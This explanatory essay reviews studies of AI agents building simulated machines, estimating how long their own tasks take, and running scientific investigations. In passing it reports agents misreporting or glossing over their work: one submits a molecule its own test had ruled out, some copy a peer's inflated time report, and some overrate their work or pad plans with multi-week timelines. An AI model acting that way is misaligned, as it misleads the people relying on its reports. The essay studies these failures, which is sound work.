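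To separate planning from building, researchers gave Gemini's written plans to other models. The resulting machines looked more like catapults and often performed better, but the models still made mistakes assembling them. Even with a plan that called for a lever, a model had to work out which face of which block to attach it to.

### Scores by model and workflow

Zhang and colleagues compared three workflows. In the simplest, a model writes the whole machine in one go. In iterative editing, the model then criticises and revises the design, and keeps revising it using reports from the simulator. The hierarchical workflow adds a planning step at the start, in which the model divides the machine into modules that it then builds one at a time.

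The table gives the mean and best scores for throwing. Each model began with up to eight attempts, and the means leave out invalid machines.

| Model | Written in one go | Iterative editing | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 / 9.0 | 11.1 / 22.0 | 15.7 / 18.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 / 9.1 | 11.3 / 11.4 | none valid |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.5 / 9.2 | 10.2 / 12.0 | 5.2 / 6.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.9 / 5.2 | 9.1 / 14.0 | 5.3 / 11.1 |
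| GPT-5 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 7.5 / 9.5 | none valid |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.8 / 4.9 | none valid | 9.1 / 9.3 |

Planning in modules helped Gemini but hurt several other models. A bad plan commits every later step to the wrong mechanism, which the model then refines instead of replacing. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is based on so few machines.

Results on other tasks varied widely. Gemini connected the cogs in 45 of 50 attempts, while Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 4, one fewer than random placement. Gemini's flying machines reached an average height of 31, while an experienced player's reached 256.

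Most of these models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, so the scores are more useful for showing how designs fail than for judging what AI can build now. The researchers also tried Codex 5.5, a much later OpenAI product than the 2021 model called Codex. With access to images, it designed cars that travelled 48 units on average, compared with 30 for Gemini's, but its catapults averaged only 5.9. Its best first attempt at a catapult scored 2.7, while a program that stuck parts together at random produced one that scored 5.7. Cars and catapults are both familiar human machines, so it's hard to see why imitation would spoil only the catapults. The more likely explanation is that a car mainly has to hold together and roll straight, while a catapult's parts have to move in the right order.

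### What the simulator's reports added

Revising designs without the simulator often failed to improve them or made them worse. When Gemini revised its hierarchical designs using only its own criticism, its average throw fell from 8.5 to 8.2 and the average distance its cars travelled fell from 28 to 18. After revisions based on simulator reports, the averages rose to 15.7 and 30.

The content of the report mattered too. Gemini's catapults averaged 9.7 when it received only the score after each attempt. It did better with a full report, which included details of what went wrong, such as block 8 breaking at 0.4 seconds. Claude Opus 4 also did better with the full report, but OpenAI o3 did better with the score alone.

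This outcome feedback can show that a counterweight does nothing if the model tries removing it. In practice, the models tended to keep their first mechanism and adjust it. Training on the results had a similar limit.

### Training a small model on the results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, in two stages. First it imitated 9,982 machines that Gemini had designed, together with Gemini's written reasoning. Three-quarters of the design requests came from descriptions of machines that Besiege players had built, but the machines themselves were Gemini's. Then came reinforcement learning with the reward

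R = V × P

where V is 1 for a valid machine and 0 for an invalid one, and P measures performance. For cars, P was the distance travelled. For catapults it was the boulder's maximum height multiplied by its horizontal distance, and the boulder also had to rise above 3 metres.

They then generated 50 machines with each version of the model:

| Version | Best throw | Mean throw | Best drive | Mean drive |
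|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.41 | 0.06 | 19.10 | 4.97 |
| After imitation | 5.54 | 0.11 | 20.23 | 4.67 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 5.92 | 0.13 | 24.08 | 3.72 |
| After both | 7.14 | 0.14 | 45.72 | 5.05 |

The best machine improved a great deal, but the typical one hardly improved. That may be enough for an engineer who can simulate 50 designs and build only the best one. But each "best" figure comes from a single machine, so it could easily change in another run. The model trained on catapults produced a car that travelled 43.70 units, although it had never been trained on cars, which suggests that some of what it learned applies to building machines in general.

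Reinforcement learning also narrowed the range of designs. The difference between two catapults can be measured by how many parts must be added, removed or swapped to turn one's parts list into the other's. Catapults by human players differed by an average of 15.7 parts. For Qwen's catapults, the average fell from 10.9 after 40 training steps to 2.4 after 400, when it was producing near-copies of one design. The training included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, like AlphaStar's, but that didn't prevent the narrowing. Training mostly corrected the positions and directions of parts and left the basic mechanism unchanged.

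This measurement came from a run that skipped the imitation stage. A model can therefore settle on one template because the template earns rewards, even if it has no human examples of the task to copy, so similar designs alone are weak evidence of cargo-cult imitation.

### People given the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 57 people, few of them expert builders, for the throwing and delivery tasks. After a ten-minute video and twenty minutes of practice, each person had up to an hour and a half to build one machine. The participants beat the language models at throwing and did about as well on average at delivery.

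People switched between planning, quick trials and starting again with another mechanism, while the models mostly kept making local repairs. Some people, like the models, predicted that a machine would work, and were surprised when it didn't.

The researchers report that people made this mistake less often, but they measured it differently in the two groups. They used questionnaires and recordings for people, but searched the models' text for words such as "stable" or "success" followed later by words such as "failed". The instructions also required the models to predict the outcome of every revision, which gave them many more chances to be wrong in writing.

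### Were the machines copied?

Zhang and colleagues measured how varied each group's catapults were, but they didn't test whether the models had copied human designs. Resemblance to human catapults wouldn't be enough to show copying, because any catapult that throws a boulder with a lever needs an arm and a pivot.

The evidence for poor spatial reasoning is better. The researchers gave models the parts lists of faulty machines and asked which parts overlapped. Gemini found 42% of the overlapping pairs, and none of the other seven models found more than 21%. The researchers also tried giving models a summary of where parts were attached and which way they faced. Five of Qwen3-Coder's revised catapults were valid with the summary and none without it. Claude Opus 4's average throw rose from 0.2 to 5.4. If the models had been copying a shape without regard to whether it worked, telling them where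 the parts were shouldn't have helped so much.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2025) found similar results with *BuildArena*, a second benchmark built on the same game. They asked nine models for vehicles, bridges and rocket-powered craft at three levels of difficulty, with 64 attempts at each. GPT-5 succeeded with 86% of its simplest bridges and 11% of its hardest. The most common construction errors were putting a part where another already was and attaching a part to a face already in use.

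Some designs in BuildArena look borrowed from human engineering, such as bridges with steel-style trusses, though the prompts showed no examples. Trusses also support bridges well, so the models may have used them for that reason. The wheels that several models put on their bridges are harder to explain as imitation. The stated reason was that the wheels' automatic brakes would hold the structure steady.

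Xia and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a copying test. They added one excellent bridge, which could carry a load of 1,000, to the prompt and asked for another bridge. GPT-5's success rate fell from 86% to 66%, and GPT-4o's fell from 41% to 25%. The average load also fell. Xia and colleagues conclude that the models copied the example instead of working out their own design.

That may be right, but the published comparison gives success rates and loads, not how closely the new bridges resembled the example. An ambitious example might also have led the models to attempt bridges with more parts, and so more chances to misplace one. Either way, a good example can make a model's work worse if the model can copy how the example looks but not how it is built.

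### Design fixation in people and models

Engineers have this problem too. In 1991 Jansson and Smith showed engineers an example design with known flaws, and the engineers reproduced the flaws in their own designs. This effect, called design fixation, resembles the way children copy an adult's needless steps. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain it through memory: an example's surface features come to mind so readily that designers copy them instead of what makes the example work. They cite research on design contests in which seeing the leading entries raised the average quality of new ones but made them less original.

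In a related experiment in Zhang and colleagues' human study, about half the participants received a design plan written by Gemini but weren't told that an AI had written it. Those with the plan mentioned 1.55 kinds of mechanism on average, compared with 2.18 among those who worked without one. Eight of the 29 people with a plan mentioned no particular mechanism, compared with 1 of the 28 without. These counts come from interviews and questionnaires, so they may not reflect what people built. Still, the AI's plan seems to have narrowed people's thinking much as an example from a colleague would.

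Studies of language models use "fixation" more loosely. De Freitas and colleagues apply it to the tendency of separate sessions with a model to produce similar ideas, and treat the training data as one large example that every session shares. They cite evidence that asking a model to list short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct increases their variety, while the same instruction has almost no effect on the variety of people's ideas. Their account explains why ideas cluster, but it doesn't show that a model repeats a flaw because an example had it.

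*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) describes behavior more like a misplaced habit. A participant asked ChatGPT for a pet area suitable for working from home, and it kept making suggestions suited to an office chair. The study also lists repeated themes and a tendency to use common words among the signs of fixation.

In October 2023, Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues (*ChatGPT as an inventor*, 2024) entered ChatGPT in a 48-hour contest to build a physical launcher for foam darts. ChatGPT made the design decisions, and two recent engineering graduates did the building. Its spring-powered launcher came second of six, with a shot of 14.8 metres. The winner used compressed air and reached 37.7 metres. ChatGPT had also started with compressed air, but abandoned it when one fitting didn't match. It then kept refining the spring launcher after progress had stalled, until the graduates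 asked it for another idea.

ChatGPT also had the graduates fit an electric motor to pull out the trigger pin, though Ege and colleagues thought a person could have pulled it by hand. The graduates were embarrassed by some of what they had to build, and couldn't tell the other teams whose ideas they were. But one of the student teams used the same motorised trigger. The teams shared a workshop, so those students may have copied ChatGPT's design.

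While preparing the contest, Ege and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT kept choosing whichever machine came last in a list of available tools. It proposed 3D printing every prototype if the list ended with a 3D printer, and laser cutting them if it ended with a laser cutter. This works as an informal test of copying, but the researchers give no counts, and OpenAI has since replaced the model many times.

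Sun and colleagues' work on coding agents and missing safety checks is the closest match to Jansson and Smith's experiment. BesiegeField would allow the same experiment with machines. Researchers could show a model a working catapult with a useless weight bolted to its base in some runs, and the same catapult without the weight in others. If the weight appeared in new designs only when the example included it, they could remove it and run the simulation again to see whether it affected the throw.

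## Project plans costed in human weeks

Programmers often report that when they ask a coding agent for a new feature, it draws up a plan in phases, with a few days for the database, a week for the server, and another week or two for the pages that users see. After the programmer approves the plan, the agent finishes the work in minutes, though it had estimated three or four weeks.

These are anecdotes, and people tend to repeat the funniest ones, but Anthropic evidently thought the habit was common enough to need a rule. *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the instructions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed to its model on 9 December 2025. One of them is never to suggest timelines like "this will take 2-3 weeks".

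The natural explanation is that models learned to plan from human plans and kept the human durations. That would be cargo-cult imitation, because a week of programming reflects how fast people type and how many hours they can work. But it is seldom clear whose time a plan covers, and a company might well need three weeks to review, approve and release a feature that an agent wrote in minutes. To test the explanation, researchers have to ask a model how long the work will take the model itself, then time the model doing it.

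### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) had four models estimate how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks and then do the task. The tasks ranged from writing "hello world" to building a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Mean of estimate ÷ actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 |
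| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 |

The two large models usually overestimated by a wide margin how long they would take. The two small open models underestimated more often than they overestimated, though a few very long estimates pulled their average ratio of estimated to actual time above 1. If every model were giving human durations, the small ones should usually have overestimated too, since they also finish much faster than a person.

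Garikaparthi describes the large models' estimates as human-scale, but that is doubtful for the harder tasks. The regular-expression engine took 12.6 seconds in one set of timings. An estimate six times as long would be a little over a minute, which is too short for a programmer to write one.

Garikaparthi also picked 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder usually finished sooner, and asked four models which task would take longer. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 right, while the other three models got close to half. GPT-5 may have been judging time by how difficult a task sounds, but the evidence for this is thin. Four of the pairs differ by less than a second, and in one of those the listed times show the harder task taking slightly longer. A model guessing at random would score as low as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four would do so is about 12%.

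The errors persisted when GPT-5 worked as an agent with tools. It took between 41 and 75 seconds on each of six jobs, such as building a web page or debugging a small project, and its estimates were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o fits the pattern less well. Four of its six jobs ran for about ten minutes each, and its estimates for those ranged from less than half to twice the actual time.

### An hour and a half for almost anything

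*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) timed coding agents on much longer jobs. Some early results came out in August 2026 in a post called *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, and the full paper followed in October.

The first experiment used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write an equivalent from scratch. Before doing anything else, the agent had to print an estimate, in minutes, of how long the task would take. The agents were Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

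| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average actual time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Estimates within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The compression exponent measures how much the estimates grow as the runs get longer. It is the slope β in

log(estimate) = α + β · log(actual time)

If the exponent β is 0, the model gives the same estimate however long the run takes, and if β is 1, a run ten times as long gets an estimate ten times as long. GPT-5.5's exponent is 0.19, so a run ten times as long gets an estimate only about 1.55 times as long (10^0.19). If a 10-minute run got an estimate of 60 minutes, a 100-minute run would get about 93. A model that always doubled the true time would also have an exponent of 1, so an exponent of 1 doesn't mean the estimates are right.

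Opus 4.8 looks well calibrated in the table mostly by luck. Both agents tended to guess around an hour and a half, and Opus happened to work for about that long. On its runs of less than 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

A person would need many hours or days to rebuild most of these programs, so a model that simply repeated human durations would have guessed much more than an hour and a half.

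The low exponents may also make the guesses look flatter than they were. GPT-5.5's runs all lasted between 5 and 38 minutes, and some of that variation was probably chance, which no forecast could have predicted. Such random variation flattens the fitted line even if the model has a fair idea of which jobs are bigger.

### Later models and a wider range of tasks

The August post then moved to 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, office work and AI research. The October paper used a revised set of 222 tasks. The figures below come from different sets of runs, so they aren't evidence of a trend.

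| Runs covered | Model | Typical estimate ÷ actual time |
|---|---|---|
| August, 470 sessions across both models | Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| August, only runs that scored at least 95% | Claude Fable 5 (124 tasks) | 3.1 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (136 tasks) | 9.9 |
| October, 222 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |

Sol's time estimates on ProgramBench were even further off on the runs where it did the job well. This helps rule out the explanation that its estimates were reasonable for a finished job and looked too long only because Sol gave up early, often after about thirty minutes whatever the task.

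Sol's figure fell from 7 in August to 3 in October. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or the set-up. The October collection has fewer quick exam questions, and the August estimates were worst on short tasks.

By October the models had also stopped guessing about the same time for every task. The exponents were 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. This is partly because the tasks varied more, and a model needs little self-knowledge to predict that a multiple-choice question will take less time than a research project. Still, between 63% and 83% of each model's forecasts were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, far below the three weeks in the programmers' story, while their median actual times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes.

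People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents predict at each step how much more of their budget they would need. The agents were also consistently too optimistic, and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to finish. This is compatible with agents overestimating how long a job takes, because an agent can do that and also overestimate its chances of completing the job. But it shows that agents don't always overestimate what a task will require.

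### Asking about a person instead

The best test of the human-duration explanation is to ask a model how long a task would take it and how long the same task would take a human. If the model gives human durations for its own tasks, the two answers should be the same.

In 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", changing only that phrase. Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Swapping "complete" for "finish" changed the estimates by only about a tenth, so a change of wording alone can't explain gaps of that size.

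One extreme case was the task of rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the Lua language. Fable estimated 480 minutes (8 hours) for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of full-time work) for a human. Sol estimated 240 and 250,000 minutes. When asked about humans, the models sometimes named the program's original author.

So the simplest explanation, that models repeat human durations, is wrong for these models, but they may start from a human duration and reduce it by too little. That would fit the gap, which varied with the size of the task from nothing on short tasks to about tenfold on long ones, and the August estimates, which were worst on short tasks. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours and an agent one hour. A model that divides the human figure by ten will estimate four hours, which is far below the human time but still four times too long.

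On tasks that involve operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, however, both models expected a human expert to be faster than they were. They evidently have some idea which kinds of work agents do slowly.

A proper test of copying would change the human durations a model sees. Researchers could put a project's old schedule in the prompt, with each job logged in hours in one version and in weeks in the other, and then ask the agent about its own time. None of these studies did this, but *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes something similar in AI Village, a project where agents from several companies work side by side on computers. After an agent had seen a colleague's estimate of time spent, its own estimate came within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one chain, a model reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed, a second confirmed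 the figure within 25 seconds, and a third adopted it. These results show that agents can copy a duration from their surroundings, but not whether they copied the weeks in their project plans from human records.

### What a clock changes

The rival explanation is that a model can't determine how fast it works. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The prompt doesn't specify which of these applies.

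How long a task takes also depends on the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and returns the results. Fable gave nearly the same ProgramBench estimates in Codex as in Claude Code. But when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later ran Fable 5.1 on 34 tasks in both, it typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex, so an estimate that ignores the scaffold can't be right for both.

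A clock greatly helps agents answer one kind of question, which is how long they have already spent on a task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents this about 23 finished tasks. The answers were almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time, and they stayed close without the tool because the record of a session is full of timestamps. When the researchers removed the timestamps, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable 5.1 and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those, their typical errors were factors of 1.7 and 1.4.

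The researchers varied the clues only for questions about finished work, so these results don't show how a clock affects forecasts. A clock can't directly show how long a job will take before it starts. When told to work for a set time, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the target, but its forecasts were off by a typical factor of 2.9. Timestamps don't fix every decision about time, either. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) tested whether agents accounted for elapsed time in their choices about using tools, and even with timestamps no model scored above 65% for agreement with human judgement.

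A forecaster needs a record of its own past jobs. Garikaparthi tried a small version of this by telling GPT-5 how wrong it had been on one task, for example that it had estimated 120 seconds and taken 28.8. On the next five tasks, its estimates averaged 2.3 times the actual time, down from 13.2 before the feedback. The comparison is weakened by the use of different tasks before and after, and Garikaparthi stresses that individual errors of two to four times remained. But such a large drop after a single correction suggests that missing information caused much of the problem.

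A fuller test would give the model a range of its own past tasks with their durations and see whether it still planned in weeks. *BRIDGE* (2026) similarly uses example tasks of different difficulty when asking models to predict human completion times.

The lack of a clock explains why the estimates are inaccurate, but not why the large models tend to overestimate. That bias could come from human durations, text about older and slower AI systems, or a habit of caution. Ordinary training on test results would do little to correct it in any of these cases, since the tests don't score the time estimate.

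### Whether the phases do anything

Human projects have phases partly because people get tired, hand work to each other and need a manager's approval for the next stage. An agent that does the whole job in one session might seem not to need phases.

The phases in an agent's plan are poor evidence of copying, though, because developers ask for them. Claude Code's December 2025 instructions banned timelines but told the model to break work into steps and use its to-do list "VERY frequently", and they included worked examples. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, says both products prompt their models to keep to-do lists on long tasks. These instructions change quickly. Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its Fable 5 models, and a member of its technical staff explained that examples "tend to constrain"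 them (The Decoder, *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*).

The closest thing to a function test comes from an engineer at Anthropic, who built a system in which one agent planned an application, another wrote it and a third tested it. In the first version, the writing agent worked in sprints, a term human software teams use for short, fixed rounds of work. Each sprint covered one feature, and the agents agreed beforehand on what would count as finished. With Opus 4.5, this system produced a game-making program whose games could be played. A single agent given the same request produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls, though the run cost less than a twentieth as much.

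Splitting the work into sprints helped because models tended to lose track of a long job as their context filled up, not because they got tired. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the writing agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The new model may not have needed them, but the application changed at the same time, so this isn't a clean test.

The other two stages were still worth keeping. Without the planner, the writing agent started coding straight away and built an application with fewer features. The tester found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Using a separate agent for testing made sense because agents tend to overrate their own work.

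Plans also give people a chance to step in. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends exploring and planning before writing code, because an agent that starts coding at once may solve the wrong problem. A person can read a one-page plan faster than the finished program, and a misunderstanding is easier to fix before the code is written.

Whether a later check-in helps depends on where it comes in the task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database by copying the records, updating the website and then deleting the old database. If it pauses before the deletion, someone could notice that half the addresses are missing, and that pause is just as valuable when the whole job takes four minutes. A pause between copying the records and updating the website may only delay the job until the owner replies.

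Bad estimates could make the useless pauses more common. An agent that expects the next phase to take two weeks has a reason to stop and ask permission, or to settle for a smaller fix. None of these studies tested whether changing the estimate changes what the agent does. Researchers could run the same job several times under each of three conditions, with a false estimate in the plan, a correct one, or none, and count how often the agent stopped early and how often the person it consulted changed anything.

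## Research agents that follow the steps of science but ignore the results

The researchers Feynman criticised followed the procedures of science but left out the part that could prove them wrong. Language-model agents now carry out whole investigations, from hypothesis to finished paper, and they may have the same fault. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 25,000 runs for this fault and reports that agents often proposed an explanation, ran a test and then ignored the result.

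### Eight kinds of scientific task

The runs covered eight domains, which differ in how much hypothesis testing they need:

- *Following a procedure:* simulating how atoms move, placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip.
- *Planning:* working out how to make a molecule from chemicals that are on sale, within a budget.
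- *Testing hypotheses:* working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the positive ions in a solution, and reconstructing a hidden network of resistors from measurements.

Ríos-García and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The other uses the model's built-in format for calling tools.

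The best agents were close to perfect on some procedural tasks when given plenty of guidance, but none reached 60% at the hardest level of the ion and molecule problems. The researchers measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions. That ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the problem, although they tested only two simple ones, which is limited evidence for that conclusion.

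### Turning a run into a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled traces, the written records of runs. They used only ReAct traces because those contain explicit reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace.

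Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver. It adds chloride, which would turn silver into a white solid, and nothing happens. In the graph, an arrow runs from the hypothesis to the test, and another from the test to the evidence. If the agent concludes there is no silver, a third arrow runs from the evidence to that judgment, and a fourth marks the judgment as contradicting the hypothesis. An update is an arrow from the old hypothesis to a revised one. If the agent adds the chloride and never refers to the outcome, no arrow leaves the evidence.

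The researchers then searched the graphs for particular shapes:

| Pattern found in the trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

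The figures for individual models are less certain than the overall ones because the text of the paper's appendix gives conflicting numbers, including 88% for unused evidence with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The figures in the table at least fit the overall results.

Agents left evidence unused in 82% of traces from procedural tasks, 66% from planning and 60% from hypothesis testing. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task required.

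### A molecule ruled out and then submitted

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown molecule, partly from its proton NMR spectrum. This kind of spectrum has a signal for each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms. The size of the signal indicates how many hydrogens are in the group, and the number of peaks depends on how many hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms. The agent went through these steps:

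1. *Hypothesis.* The molecule is an isopropyl ester, which contains a carbon atom with two identical CH₃ groups attached.
2. *Test.* The agent simulated the spectrum that this molecule would produce.
3. *Evidence.* The simulation had a signal for six hydrogens, three from each CH₃ group. The measured spectrum had a signal in almost the same place, but for only three.
4. *Judgment.* The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
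5. *Commitment.* Two messages later, it explained that "simulations are approximations" and submitted the isopropyl ester.

A simulation may well misplace a signal slightly, but approximation is a poor explanation for this mismatch because the six hydrogens come from the proposed structure itself. The agent also cited a signal with four peaks as support for its answer. Four peaks usually indicate three neighbouring hydrogens, but the central hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours.

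In this trace, the agent formed a hypothesis, ran a relevant test and read the result correctly, but it did not revise the hypothesis. It submitted the structure it had proposed before running the simulation, so the test had no effect on its answer.

Older systems made this step compulsory. DENDRAL, a program from 1965, also worked out molecular structures from spectra, and it eliminated candidates that didn't fit. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam gave each hypothesis a probability, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, and revised the probabilities after each result. The standard rule for such revisions is Bayes' rule:

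P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. Suppose the isopropyl ester starts at 80%. The chance of measuring only three hydrogens is 1% if it is the right molecule, by mistake, and 50% if it is the wrong one. The new probability is then 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 7%. A program that applies this rule can't record the result and leave the probability at 80%. However, Adam worked on a narrow problem, with its background knowledge and hypotheses written out in formal logic. Language-model agents can take on many more kinds of problem, but nothing forces them to revise a hypothesis when a result counts against it.

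### What the percentages leave open

A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused, so the share of all evidence that agents ignored could be much lower. For example, if an agent runs ten tests and uses each result 89% of the time, the chance that it uses all ten is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, so 69% of its traces would contain an unused result.

Some of those results may not have needed attention. Every tool response counted as evidence under the labelling model's instructions, which would include a routine confirmation that a file had been saved. This may help explain why the rate was highest in procedural tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, so it had more chances to leave a result unused.

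Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, but its trace still counts towards the 71%. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21% and 24%. A trace can contain both, but at least the stronger model seems to have often responded to contrary evidence.

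The labelling is also open to doubt. Three experts reviewed the labels and arrows in 25 traces, and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. But they approved nearly everything, and two people who each approved 96% of items at random would agree about 92% of the time. The most important findings also depend on missing arrows, and the labelling model was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. An agent may also have used a result without saying so in its trace.

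Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they report no comparable measurements of people. Their standard comes largely from the philosophy of science, and working scientists may fall short of it too. When Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern in 1982 that physicists thought impossible, other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, though it later won him a Nobel Prize. To find out whether agents are worse than people, researchers could ask chemists to think aloud while solving the same problems, then label the transcripts the same way. In the catapult experiment described earlier, people changed their basic approach more readily than models did, but that was a different kind of task.

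The study shows that agents sometimes carried out the steps of a test but ignored the result, and the molecule trace is a clear example. It doesn't show how often they ignored evidence that mattered, or that human scientists would do better.

### Starting from part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They collected both successful and failed runs of the same tasks, using tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time. Each new attempt began with either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but its last one or two. Software reran the old tool calls so that the results matched the current state of the experiment. The agent then continued as if the steps were its own.

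Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate at predicting material properties. In identifying molecules and ions and in planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

According to the paper's abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persisted even after agents received nearly complete successful runs. But the paper reports success rates for this experiment, not new graphs, so the results can't show whether agents still ignored evidence. Early steps might also not help for the simpler reason that any agent can do them itself. An ion problem, for example, may begin with looking up the possible ions and the available chemicals.

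When an agent's history contained late steps from failed runs, success at identifying ions and molecules fell to 12% or less. This resembles the copying test, because changing the reasoning in the agent's history changed what it did next, and agents seem to have continued the mistaken reasoning. In the ion tasks, though, repeating the failed run's tests also used up a limited sample, so some agents may have had too little left to correct the mistake.

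### Stronger agents and weak experiments

All three models in the study are now well behind the best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that AI research needs. There seem to be no graphs of this kind for the newest models, but two other studies examined in detail how later agents handled their results.

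In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it has handled before. The other was about the personas that language models adopt. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

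The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. They also took account of evidence against their hypotheses. Both began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments went badly. In the persona project, the agent tested a rival method, and the results overturned its own main claim. In the other project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the paper's conclusion, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

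The agents put too much trust in weak experiments. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using data it had artificially altered. With more than 100 hours left, it then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

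The agents made similarly limited use of feedback on their papers, revising the text but not the research. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never accepted the work, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although each ended with more than half its model budget unspent.

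Kirgis and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents stop early because they learned from human data and don't recognise how much they can do in a few hours. If they're right, this would be another case of AI copying a human timescale that no longer applies. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have made them more likely to report negative results.

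Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The organisers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw most of the same failures. That agent did find real data for its tests, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas.

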